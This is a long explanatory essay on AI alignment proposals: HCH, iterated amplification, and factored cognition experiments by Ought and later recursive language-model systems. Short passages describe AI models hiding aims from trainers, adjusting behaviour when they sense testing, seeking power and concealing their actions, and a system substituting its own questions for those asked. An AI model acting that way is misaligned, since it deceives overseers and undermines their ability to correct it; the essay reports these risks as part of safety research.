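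Christiano later proposed a version called strong HCH, in which copies can use pointers and hold a conversation. In the basic version, an assistant is gone once she has answered, so a copy who gets an unclear answer can only start again with a fresh assistant. In strong HCH, she can send the same assistant a follow-up message, give another copy a pointer to that assistant, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different question. Human workers cannot return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought suggests that a new worker read the record and continue from it. The original version is now often called weak HCH, as *Epistemology of HCH* notes, although many people use "HCH" for either.

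In principle, even the weak version is very powerful. Christiano's example is chess. To find out whether White can win from a position, the person lists White's possible moves and asks her copies whether White wins after each one. Her copies do the same for Black's replies, and a copy who receives a finished game just states the result. If every copy handles her small step correctly, the first copy's answer is correct too, even though nobody in the tree needs to be good at chess. They do have to watch for repeated positions, because a chain of questions that returned to its starting point could support any answer.

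*Weak HCH accesses EXP* extends this well beyond games. It proves that a system that imitates weak HCH could in principle solve every problem in EXP, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows exponentially with some power of the question's length. An earlier proof covered only problems that need a modest amount of memory. These proofs assume that every small step goes right, and they allow trees far too large for anyone to run, so they are weak evidence of what a tree of 11,111 fallible people could do.

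### Versions that someone could build

Running HCH exactly would require perfect imitations of a person. Christiano therefore defines versions that use whatever technology is available. If *P* is a program that makes predictions, HCHᴾ is *P*'s prediction of what the person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Another version uses a reinforcement learner *A*, a program that learns by trial and error to earn high scores. Here max-HCHᴬ is the answer *A* gives to get the best evaluation from the person, who consults max-HCHᴬ before she judges. In a third version, traders bet on what the person will say after consulting the market, and the market's forecast is the answer.

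HCHᴾ differs from *P*'s prediction of HCH. Nobody can run HCH, so *P* has no examples of its answers to learn from. But a real person can question *P* and write an answer, and *P* can learn from that. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions than a program that predicts HCH directly, but it is easier to build.

In the earlier essay on considered judgment he works out how this could go. The program answers most questions alone. For about one in a hundred, the developers also pick a training question, which a real person answers with the program's help, and they add her answer to the examples. If they pick the training questions at random, nearly all of them will be meaningless strings of characters. The program could then be right about 99.999 per cent of random questions and wrong about every question that makes sense. So Christiano has the program learn which questions people really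 put to it, and draws the training questions from its predictions of those. (Iterated amplification later took up the idea of training a model to stand in for the copies.)

In Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, Christiano warns that even a seemingly safe AI that only does what its user would do shares a weakness with Dr. Evil, a villain in a philosophical puzzle. Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and his surroundings, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Since he can't tell whether he is the duplicate, he has a reason to surrender. Similarly, if the AI's predictor gives enough weight to the possibility that it is running inside someone else's simulation, it may predict what the simulators would have the user do.

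No version can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it, and each might be less capable. Christiano's intuition is that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its learner, but that the versions built on predictions or a market probably could not match their predictor or market. A plausible reason is that a learner can offer any answer the person can recognise as good, including one she would never have thought of, whereas a predictor has to give the answer she would have given.

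### Why the answers might deserve trust

Christiano considers HCH the best available way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he says it has plenty of problems and, in another version of *Humans Consulting HCH*, calls it a "pretty problematic model". Nobody can compare its answers with real examples of enlightened judgment, because there are none. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, people can only check HCH against their intuitions, such as that an enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives and should not change without new information. An older proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, defines what a person truly wants as what she would want if she knew all the facts, had time to consider every option and understood her own biases. That definition gives developers an aim but no procedure, whereas HCH describes a procedure they can try to approximate.

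One reason to trust the tree is that the person makes every decision in it. If the copies are faithful and she is honest and careful, each of them will try to help whoever asked the question. She can also use them to check one another. Christiano suggests in the essay on considered judgment that she could ask before each step whether it might introduce an error, and before reading an answer whether it might mislead her. She could also work out an answer in several ways and compare the results. He likens this to computing on unreliable hardware, where checking helps only if it removes errors faster than it adds them. His intuition is that a careful person would meet that condition.

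A careful person might still not be clever enough. Christiano argues that a four-year-old with the same machine would still play terrible chess and have no sensible opinion about political economy, because a child that age does not think to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?" Adults do, and he thinks there is a good chance that they have crossed a threshold beyond which more copies bring steady progress. If there is no such threshold, a more intelligent being might regard our considered judgment much as we regard the child's. Even then, he expects our considered judgment to be much wiser than our ordinary judgment.

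A person's good character can also keep HCH from answering the question it was given. *Epistemology of HCH* makes this point by adapting Joe Collman's argument about debates between AI systems. A person who cares above all about the good of the world may decide that reporting something else matters more than answering the question. For example, someone might ask about a film review and get a treatment for cancer. Many people would welcome the treatment, but a system that chooses its own questions is no longer the question-answerer its designers set out to build.

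Christiano's main reservation is about caution. As he puts it in the post that defines HCH, the more guarded the person is, the less capable the system becomes, although it is more likely to reflect her interests. The tree of 11,111 copies gives an idea of the price. If every copy spends five of her ten questions on checking, only

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

copies work on the town's question itself, about seven per cent of the total. The other 10,330 are checking someone's work or helping someone who is. Christiano does not know whether a prudent person could make the system both as capable as its components and faithful to her judgment.

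## Iterated amplification: training a model to stand in for the tree

If everyone in an HCH tree asks ten questions, each extra level makes the tree about ten times larger. Even with perfect imitations of the person, running a deep tree for every question would take too much computation. Iterated amplification instead builds up the tree's abilities one level at a time.

### The loop

The developers begin with a model A₀ that imitates a person, H, on questions she can answer alone. They then give her harder questions and as many copies of A₀ as she wants. She splits each question into parts, puts the parts to the copies and combines their answers. Amplify(H, A₀) stands for this team of one person and many copies. The team is slow, but its answers should be better than A₀'s. The developers collect its answers to a large number of questions and train a new model, A₁, to give the same answers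 straight away, without any splitting. This is the distillation step. Next she works with copies of A₁, the developers train A₂ on the results, and so on:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. In the first round, the person might ask copies of A₀ which design would be more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. A₀ answers the cost question as the person would after an hour's work, perhaps with a decent figure for construction and nothing about upkeep. The person weighs the answers and recommends a design. At another point in the same round, the developers give her the cost question by itself. She splits it into construction, maintenance and disruption during the building work, and adds up the answers.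 The developers then train A₁ on both results, along with thousands of others.

In the second round she asks A₁ the same three questions about the two designs. The answer about cost now covers maintenance and disruption, because A₁ has learned to answer as she did when she had help. She can make a better recommendation without doing more work, and A₂ learns to give that recommendation in one step.

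If she spends an hour on each question and asks ten subquestions, an answer from A₀ represents one hour of her work. An answer from A₁ represents 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 hours, one from A₂ represents 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 hours, and one from A₄ represents 11,111 hours, as much as the whole tree used for the sea wall question. Each team still contains at most one person and ten copies of the model.

The match with HCH would be exact if every model learned perfectly. A₀ would answer as the person does alone, as HCH₀ does. If Aₙ answers like HCHₙ, a person who consults Aₙ gets the same answers as she would from HCHₙ, so her own answers are by definition those of HCHₙ₊₁. Aₙ₊₁ learns to give these answers, so it matches HCHₙ₊₁.

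Real models would only come close, and how close depends partly on the questions they are trained on. If the first round had included no questions about cost alone, A₁ would have had to guess. Christiano and his co-authors therefore make the designer responsible for choosing training questions that cover the subquestions the person will ask later.

The final model replaces the tree, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally reach its answers in some other way, perhaps with rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. They see this as important because solving an interesting problem in independent pieces can be very inefficient. But one reason for trusting HCH no longer applies to the model. In the tree, the person makes every decision, and an inspector could in principle read how any copy reached her answer, whereas with A₂ the inspector would have only the answer.

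### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017), Christiano pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, already worked much like this. It had reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself. The program learns two functions of the board position: *p* predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and *v* predicts who will win. To choose a move, the program runs a 1,600-step tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations using *p* and *v* as guides. Training then adjusts *p* to predict the move the search chose. With a better *p*, the same search finds better moves, which become the new training targets for *p*.

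The search corresponds to amplification, and training *p* corresponds to distillation. Iterated amplification replaces the search with a person who splits up questions.

Christiano and colleagues call their method very similar to expert iteration, the technique behind AlphaGo Zero. The main difference is that the rules of Go determine who has won, while the only standard for judging a transport design is the way the person combines the answers she gets. OpenAI, where they did the work, described expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal and iterated amplification as building one up from easy tasks.

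A commenter on Christiano's post noted that a simulated game of Go produces a winner even if both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero always has something to learn from. A model that consults copies of itself has no such check. Another participant agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded and more likely to be stable, and said this partly motivated the 2018 experiments.

Doing without an outside objective has an advantage, though. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and Christiano thought it unclear where anyone would get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. The loop only needs a way to improve a model's answers. He thought tree search would be unsafe for this outside games, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep the system aligned. But he thought giving an aligned model more time to think might make it both smarter and better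 aligned.

### What has to hold in every round

In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what people want it to do. Such a system can still make mistakes. The safety argument for iterated amplification works by induction. Suppose A₀ is aligned because it imitates a well-meaning person. If a team of that person and copies of an aligned model is aligned, and a model that learns from an aligned team is aligned too, then A₁ is aligned, and so is every later model. The team should also be more capable than the model it trains, which is how the proposal aims to oversee systems more capable than a person.

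A team of well-meaning members can still be misaligned, as in the example of the nerve-agent factory. The person who leads an amplified team is better placed than the copies in that example, because she sees the original question and decides what to ask. But in later rounds she relies on answers she could not have checked alone. Christiano proposed further procedures, reliability amplification and security amplification, to stop mistakes and manipulation from building up.

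The team also has to be more capable than one copy, or the next model will have nothing to learn. Christiano and colleagues think this is likely, partly because even a small gain is enough. The next model can still learn from ten copies that together do 10 per cent better than one. The copies can work one after another if the problem does not split into parallel tasks. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite internal politics, which the copies avoid because developers train each one only to solve the problem it receives.

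Distillation may be harder to trust. One reader of Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post called making distillation safe the hardest challenge of the approach. Ordinary training brings a model's answers closer to the team's on the training questions, but it does not determine why the model gives them. A model with some other aim might hide it, as one of Bostrom's emulations might while on trial. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a November 2026 lecture in which Christiano warned that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

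The risk also depends on how the model learns. As with max-HCH, a model trained to earn high scores from the team may find better answers than one trained to imitate the team, but it may also find answers that only look better. Christiano and his co-authors used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would require training on scores.

Safe distillation could also be slow. The same reader imagined OpenAI building an aligned, generally capable agent with a version that uses only supervised learning (training on examples with answers) plus whatever makes that learning safe. The reader gave a 5 per cent chance that this would take at most twice as long as building an unrestricted agent, and a 30 per cent chance that it would take at most ten times as long. Christiano was more hopeful. In another post from 2017, he put the chance that the basic strategy could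 eventually train harmless versions of state-of-the-art reinforcement learners at "perhaps as high as 50%".

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested what repeated training does to a disposition. They gave a language model a trait such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained a second model on the first one's outputs, a third on the second one's, and so on. When every new model started from the same original and learned only from its predecessor's text, the trait mostly persisted or faded. In one set of 270 trials, it grew in only 12. Small changes could reverse the result. Superstitious optimism grew stronger with 24 initial examples but almost vanished by the sixth round with 26.

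Traits did grow reliably when the researchers kept training one model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. Restarting from the original model in each round mostly prevented this growth.

For iterated amplification, the results suggest that an unwanted trait would probably not grow stronger through imitation alone. Developers would not want good intentions to fade, however. With enough data, a trait could last at least 20 rounds, which is encouraging for traits they want to keep. But the traits in these experiments were easy to recognise in ordinary conversation, and no person was coordinating the models, so the results provide little evidence about hidden aims or about amplification itself.

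### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could learn anything difficult without an outside standard of success. Their model, X, began by giving random answers rather than imitating H, and a short hand-written program served as H.

The program receives a question, asks X a series of subquestions and then gives an answer. A second model learns from records of these sessions to predict what the program would ask and conclude. This second model then takes the program's place and answers many more questions with X's help, and X trains on the results. All of these steps run at the same time. The team consults an average of X's recent versions, which seemed to make training more stable.

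There were five tasks, each with questions about a randomly generated structure:

| Task | What X had to work out | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | where an element ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 elements | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another | 6,000 |
| Union find | which label belongs to the group that contains a given point, among 64 points | 20,000 |
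| Shortest path | the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | the sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

For the first task, suppose the question is where element *x* ends up after 13 shuffles. If σ stands for one shuffle, the program uses

σ¹³(*x*) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(*x*))).

To find where *x* is after 13 shuffles, the program asks X where *x* is after six, asks where the element in that position goes after six more, and looks up the last shuffle itself. X's answers are useless at the start, but the program can handle two or three shuffles by looking them up one at a time. Once X has learned those cases, the program and X together can handle up to seven shuffles, then 15, 31 and 63.

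To find the first step from one point towards another, the program for the shortest-path task queries X with that same question. It gets a second suggestion either by querying X again or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point. If both suggestions are neighbours of the starting point, it queries X for the distance from each to the destination and returns the closer one. As a plain recursive definition, this would never end, because answering the question requires first answering the same question. It works in training because X always gives some answer, however bad, and a random neighbour will sometimes improve on it.

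X was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It read the whole structure, while the program could look up only individual facts about it. The researchers began with structures of size 8 and made them larger whenever X predicted at least 85 per cent of the team's answers.

For comparison, ordinary supervised training of the same kind of model on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks with at most modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The program standing in for the expert answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries, so a real expert would have had to supply hundreds or thousands of times fewer examples than supervised training used. Most of the work moved to the computer, which had to generate the training answers.

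X was always a little less accurate than the team it was learning from. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at a given level than X was on questions one level shallower, because the team needed several correct answers from X to answer each question. Despite these losses, X learned to answer the deepest questions.

The paper acknowledges that its tasks leave a lot out. A hand-written program split up the questions, so the experiments don't show that people can split up interesting real problems, or that a model could learn their messier ways of doing it. The researchers chose tasks with known answers so that they could measure success, but the method is meant for tasks where nobody can supply the answers. They also started with a set of questions that already covered all the subquestions, and a real project would have to put together such a set itself.

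The experiments also could not test whether the loop preserves good intentions. The program that stood in for the person had no values to pass on, and X could only answer puzzles correctly or incorrectly. The experiments are still good evidence that the loop can be stable and efficient when someone knows how to split the questions.

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) proposed more realistic follow-ups. One would test whether learning to split up problems works better than ordinary supervised training on high-school mathematics. Another would train neural networks on the internal behaviour of computer programs.

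### Christiano's turn to other problems

By 2021 Christiano had changed direction. He told Filan that until a year earlier he had mostly written code, but "now I just stare at whiteboards". He had come to think that splitting questions could not reproduce an important part of what neural networks learn.

His example is the height of the Eiffel Tower, which somebody has to look up or measure because breaking the question into easier ones won't reveal it. A network trained on huge amounts of text may be able to give the height, having learned it along with other facts and patterns that no person could list. A team of people could perhaps match the network by studying all the same text. But the loop requires that the model also be able to do every piece of a task, and a model that can give the height can't necessarily find it out.

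Christiano therefore considered adding a reference manual. Training would search for the manual that best helps people with a task they can score, such as predicting the next word on a web page. People would then trust the manual and use it to help split up harder questions. He called this imitative generalization. The manual might have to be very large, since a network may have billions of parameters, and he thought the approach was "completely screwed" if the manual had to be written as text. Even a complete manual might be useless to its readers. For example, a network might predict the world by tracking atoms, and knowing the position of every atom would not tell a person where the people were.

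In 2021 he was working mainly on this mismatch between human concepts and a network's. He was still interested in having AI systems help people evaluate harder and harder answers, but he no longer expected splitting alone to be enough.

Christiano later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he currently thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves while AI research is accelerating.

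### The same loop without the person

In April 2025 the company Deep Cogito released language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and said it had trained them by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", another name for Christiano's method. In Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), amplification means spending more computation on a question, for example by reasoning step by step, checking answers or generating several. The company then trains the model to produce the improved results directly, and repeats both steps. A small team developed the models in about 75 days, and the largest outperformed a model of the same size that Meta had distilled from a much larger one. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the approach to a model with 671 billion parameters.

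Deep Cogito calls this an alignment strategy and counts it as an advantage that the overseer's intelligence does not limit the result. But in Christiano's version, human values enter through a person's decisions about how to split the questions and combine the answers, and Deep Cogito's loop has no such person. The closest support for Deep Cogito's description is Christiano's 2017 suggestion that thinking longer might make a well-meaning model better aligned as well as smarter. He was writing about models that were already close to aligned, and better test results do not show that a model is close to aligned.

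Other developers train models to combine their own drafts. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025), a model writes several short drafts in parallel, summarises them and uses the summary to write a better answer. This raised its results on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, by 11 per cent on the 2024 problems and 9 per cent on the 2025 problems. Training the model on the whole procedure added about 5 per cent more. The drafts resemble the work of a small team of copies, but the training relies on rewards for answers that a computer can verify. This makes it closer to AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games with clear winners, than to a loop in which human judgement is the only standard.

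Some work borrows little more than the name of iterated amplification. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in which a stronger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek generates five million examples to train a smaller model. Iterated amplification tries to do without a stronger teacher, because nobody has one for tasks beyond the best existing system.

The safety argument has therefore not carried over with the technique. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that developers now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents "to get as much reward as they can". He warns that this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done, and he thinks recent incidents have made the danger more than theoretical.

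## Factored cognition: can hard thinking be divided into short pieces?

In the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, a hand-written program split every question into parts, so the results did not show whether people can split questions for which nobody could write such a program. Ought set out to study this that year. HCH and iterated amplification both depend on the answer, because they gain capability by dividing work among copies. If many hard problems cannot be divided, developers who want capable systems will build them in other ways, even if a divided system would be easier to trust.

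### The hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines the term as any mechanism that breaks sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Its thought experiment begins with a person who has 15 minutes and a computer. She can look up facts and do calculations, but if she has never studied physics, she cannot learn enough in that time to explain what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry breaks. She then gets 100 fast copies of herself as assistants, each with 15 minutes, and every assistant gets 100 more, as in HCH. The hypothesis is that a large enough tree could solve problems far beyond what any member could manage in 15 minutes.

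The pieces have to be self-contained, meaning that someone can solve one without knowing anything about the wider task, as Goldhaber and Evans explain in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. A worker who helps with a physics problem should not need to see the problem, or even know it is about physics. Teams hardly ever work like this. The people who design an electric car's battery, for example, know they are helping to build a car.

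Language models could not yet do this kind of work in 2018, so Ought used people. It kept their time short partly because a model would later learn from records of their thinking, and researchers can record thousands of people thinking for ten minutes but hardly anyone thinking for ten years. Short shifts also let a supervisor follow the reasoning, because when every worker starts fresh and soon leaves, the group has to keep everything it learns in written questions and answers.

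A short time limit also makes it possible to test the idea on a small scale. Ought could check whether people with ten minutes each could solve a problem that takes one person an hour, even though nobody can check whether copies with an hour each could do a century of research.

Ought looked for problems that would be hard to divide, such as an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has spent weeks on easier exercises and developed a sense of what will work. Workers with 15 minutes each, who have never opened the book, would have to replace that sense with written notes. In mid-2018, Ought described its workers as people "who don't know the big picture" and had two prototype programs, Mosaic and Patchwork, for experiments in dividing problems among them.

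### What each worker sees

Suppose someone asks why Anna, a character in a 300-page novel, crashes her car. None of the workers has read the novel, and each has 15 minutes, enough to read about ten pages. They pass the novel around as a pointer labelled "text 1".

| Worker | What she sees | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Why does Anna crash her car in text 1?" | asks worker 2 where the crash happens |
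| 2 | "On which page of text 1 does Anna crash her car?" | cuts the text into 30 parts and hands them out |
| 3 to 32 | "Does Anna crash her car here?" and ten pages | one finds the crash on page 214, the others answer no |
| 33 | "What does Anna notice just before the crash on page 214?" | answers "a man in a green coat at a bus stop" |
| 34 | "Why might a man in a green coat upset Anna? See text 1." | cuts the text into 30 parts and hands them out |
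| 35 to 64 | "Is there anything here about Anna and a green coat?" and ten pages | one reports that Anna's brother drowned in a green coat |

Worker 1 can now answer that Anna probably took the stranger for her dead brother. The 64 workers have spent a total of up to 16 hours on this, while one person could have read the whole novel in seven and a half hours.

They also needed some luck, because worker 33 did not know that the colour of the coat mattered. If she had answered "a man at a bus stop", nobody would have searched for a coat, and the worker who read about the drowning would have had no reason to mention one. Someone reading the whole novel might remember the coat without having looked for it.

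### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work on mathematical puzzles in relay. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on iterated amplification. According to Ought's December 2018 update, the aim was to see how people divide work when they don't have to use a tree of questions.

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically, and each required both a mathematical idea and working code. One of the easier ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received only the puzzle. After ten minutes, a new player took over the notes and code, and the relay continued until someone computed the right answer.

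The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. The time spent varied between puzzles, however, and only 25 had chains of more than five people.

The longest chain had 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. It made good progress, but one line of its code mishandled the first digit of each number, and nobody found the mistake. A player with ten minutes could study the puzzle or search the program, but had little time for both.

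One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document that took the whole ten minutes to read. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step. In a puzzle about prime numbers, for instance, someone had noted that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The participant could write that test without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than a person working alone. They made no rigorous comparison, and practice might have helped. A relay is also harder than a tree in one respect, because each player has to read everything the earlier players left, which grows with every turn, while a worker in a tree reads only her own question and the answers to the questions she asks.

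### Judging arguments one step at a time

In 2019 Ought moved to tree-shaped experiments with Mosaic, in which people saw only their own part of the tree. Ought (2020) published the most detailed results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell a good argument from a bad one.

In each trial, an expert read a whole film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false. In the full version of the argument, a few subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

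The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with about 200 characters of quotation for it and 200 against it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates. Ought accepted a claim only if every step of the argument passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. When judges saw only the main claim, their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, so they could not guess the answers. With the full arguments and the most favourable way of combining the estimates, the procedure accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones.

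The judges did catch some of the false claims. The weakest step got a combined rating below 25 per cent in nine arguments for false claims and in only one argument for a true claim.

But Ought chose the most favourable setting after seeing the data. Under that setting, roughly, a step passed if every judge's estimate for it was above 23 per cent. With a more ordinary rule, which required three quarters of the estimates to be above 50 per cent, accuracy fell below 60 per cent. The results depended so much on the rule because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps, even though a typical argument had only about four. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimates for false claims were mostly above 50 per cent.

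Some mistakes came directly from hiding the rest of the text. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on immature adults. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full review, the difficulty is that

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, although P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

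The review made the characters' ages clear through remarks scattered over several paragraphs, but the second expert could not fit these remarks into a short rebuttal.

In another argument, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread. But they gave no evidence that he was glad because of the politics, and he was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that this evidence was missing. The second expert could respond only with quotations, and no quotation can show that something is missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed under the ordinary rule.

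Ought proposed to let experts rebut a step in their own words, to make the steps simpler and to build larger trees. Larger trees would help only if accuracy rises with depth, which the study could not show. Arguments in which quotations supported the main claim directly reached 65 per cent accuracy at their best setting, compared with 69 per cent for the two-level arguments, but some judges of the two-level arguments saw more text.

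The experiment also left out much of what a tree would have to do. The experts who divided each argument had read the whole review, so it did not test whether workers with little context could find a good division. The experts were also Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study and had instructions to choose claims that suited a two-level argument.

### From human workers to language models

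Ought lists no later experiments with human workers among its work on factored cognition. In September 2022 it released a programming library for combining calls to language models, and a tutorial called *Factored Cognition*. The tutorial uses "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. It contrasts process-based systems, in which people can understand and supervise each step, with outcome-based systems, which developers train on final results alone. Recipes make a model's reasoning explicit and so easier to supervise, which is useful even for questions the model could answer in a single call.

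By then there was some evidence that dividing a problem into steps could also make a model more accurate. The research group EleutherAI had given GPT-3, a language model from 2020, arithmetic problems with nested brackets. The model solved 66 per cent of the simplest problems when it worked on one operation at a time, against 15 per cent when it answered directly. With three levels of brackets, it solved 17 per cent step by step and under 2 per cent directly. Working in steps helped at every level, but one wrong step was enough to make an answer wrong.

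### The sceptics' case

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that ordinary companies had already shown how badly people divide intellectual work, though he described his critique as deliberately one-sided. He thought that most people in large bureaucracies are decent and want to help, but that bureaucracies still perform poorly because coordination is scarce. He expected a tree of well-meaning copies to have the same problem.

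In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner who knows no law needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know the business. People have had centuries and plenty of money to make this cooperation work, yet he expects that an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. A participant in the relay trials had also told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that when a group succeeded, it was often because one person ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

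Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But he objects to relying on division as the main method of alignment, because it would then have to work on nearly every problem that comes up. A single subproblem that people cannot divide could spoil the result.

An engineer who shares this view argued that some design work needs a single mind that understands most of the project. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only if they keep explaining things to each other until they all have that understanding. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser is to use a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone realises that the customer never needed the feature. A specialist who is asked only about the laser will look for a solution in the laser. The engineer therefore thought that a hundred people with a tenth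 of the time each could not replace the ten.

Coordination can take a lot of time even when everyone wants the same thing. During the early pandemic, the members of one shared house spent hours every week negotiating which risks each of them could take. They later agreed that anyone could do anything, but had to pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They trusted one another to report honestly throughout. The negotiations had been slow because the housemates had to find out how much each activity was worth to the person who wanted it, and the price made this unnecessary.

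### Larger trees, stored divisions and ordinary thought

Defenders of division reply that copies, unlike employees, would have no careers or departments to protect. It would also be worth spending years on a method of working together, they say, because only one model would have to learn it, whereas a firm has to train every new employee. Wentworth accepted the point about training but was less impressed by the lack of office politics, because he had seen coordination problems in companies of about 20 people who did share a goal.

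These trees also differ from human organisations in size. If each worker asks two questions, a hundred rounds of iterated amplification would approximate a tree with about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use methods that take too much labour for any human organisation. Wentworth answered that organisations usually get worse as they grow, and that he saw no reason to expect this trend to reverse at some enormous size.

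Each worker in a larger tree would also need fewer new ideas if the system stored successful ways of dividing tasks. Many tasks involve doing the same thing to every item in a list, so the system could record how one worker handled this and reuse the record whenever the same situation came up. This alone would not make huge trees practical, because if a task needs a trillion steps and the records cover 90 per cent of them, a hundred billion remain. A trained model would have to replace whole branches, as in iterated amplification.

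Some defenders had expected the human experiments to go badly. Before anyone had played the relay game, one predicted that dividing a five-hour puzzle into ten-minute turns would make it more than 50 times slower and so require more than 1,500 players. Ought had chosen difficult tasks because success on them would have supported a case for safety, so its failures are weaker evidence about easier tasks or about trees with many more workers.

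Another reply is that ordinary thought is already factored. Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in her head will probably work out 10 × 17 = 170 and 2 × 17 = 34, then add them to get 204. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks herself what the friend enjoys, then what the friend has complained about recently. Each step takes a moment, and hard thinking may consist of very many such steps.

Even if this is right, a tree may still do much worse than a single person with plenty of time, because that person can keep changing her questions. Suppose each answer improves her understanding of a problem by a fraction *c*, and better understanding leads to better questions. After *t* questions her understanding has grown by a factor of

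(1 + *c*)ᵗ.

If *c* is one tenth, ten questions multiply her understanding by about 2.6, and a hundred questions multiply it by nearly 14,000. A worker with 15 minutes may have time for only ten questions. Each answer she gets can be much better than what the lone thinker would find in a moment, because a whole branch of the tree has worked on it, but she has few chances to realise that she has been asking the wrong thing.

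The worker could ask her assistants what to ask next. Ought expected such reasoning about how to reason to be critical to both the promise and the difficulty of factored cognition. Asking the assistants works well at the start, when they need to know only the original question. Later, the best next question depends on everything the worker has found out, which she has to fit into a message that someone else can absorb in 15 minutes.

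### Models that call themselves

Researchers can now run such trees with language models as the workers. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system that handles a long text much as Ought's workers handle a pointer. The text stays outside the model, which at first receives only the text's length and a short extract. The model then writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece and stores the answers. In the standard version, the called models cannot make further calls. Most earlier methods for dividing long texts, such as those for summarising books, were specific to one task, but here the model decides how to divide the work.

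The gains were largest when the answer depended on almost every part of the text. In one test, the model had to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. Dividing the work raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 44 to 56 out of 100. In a harder version, the model had to compare nearly every pair of entries. GPT-5 scored 0.1 alone, 58 with one level of calls and 76 with three.

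When the task was to find a few facts in a thousand documents, GPT-5 alone scored zero because the documents did not fit into its input. The recursive system scored 91, but a version that could search the documents with code but not call other models scored 88, so most of the gain came from keeping the documents outside the model.

More levels did not always help. A weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 66 on questions about computer code when it made no calls and 44 with three levels, partly because its programs often contained errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the work with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and answers in the wrong format.

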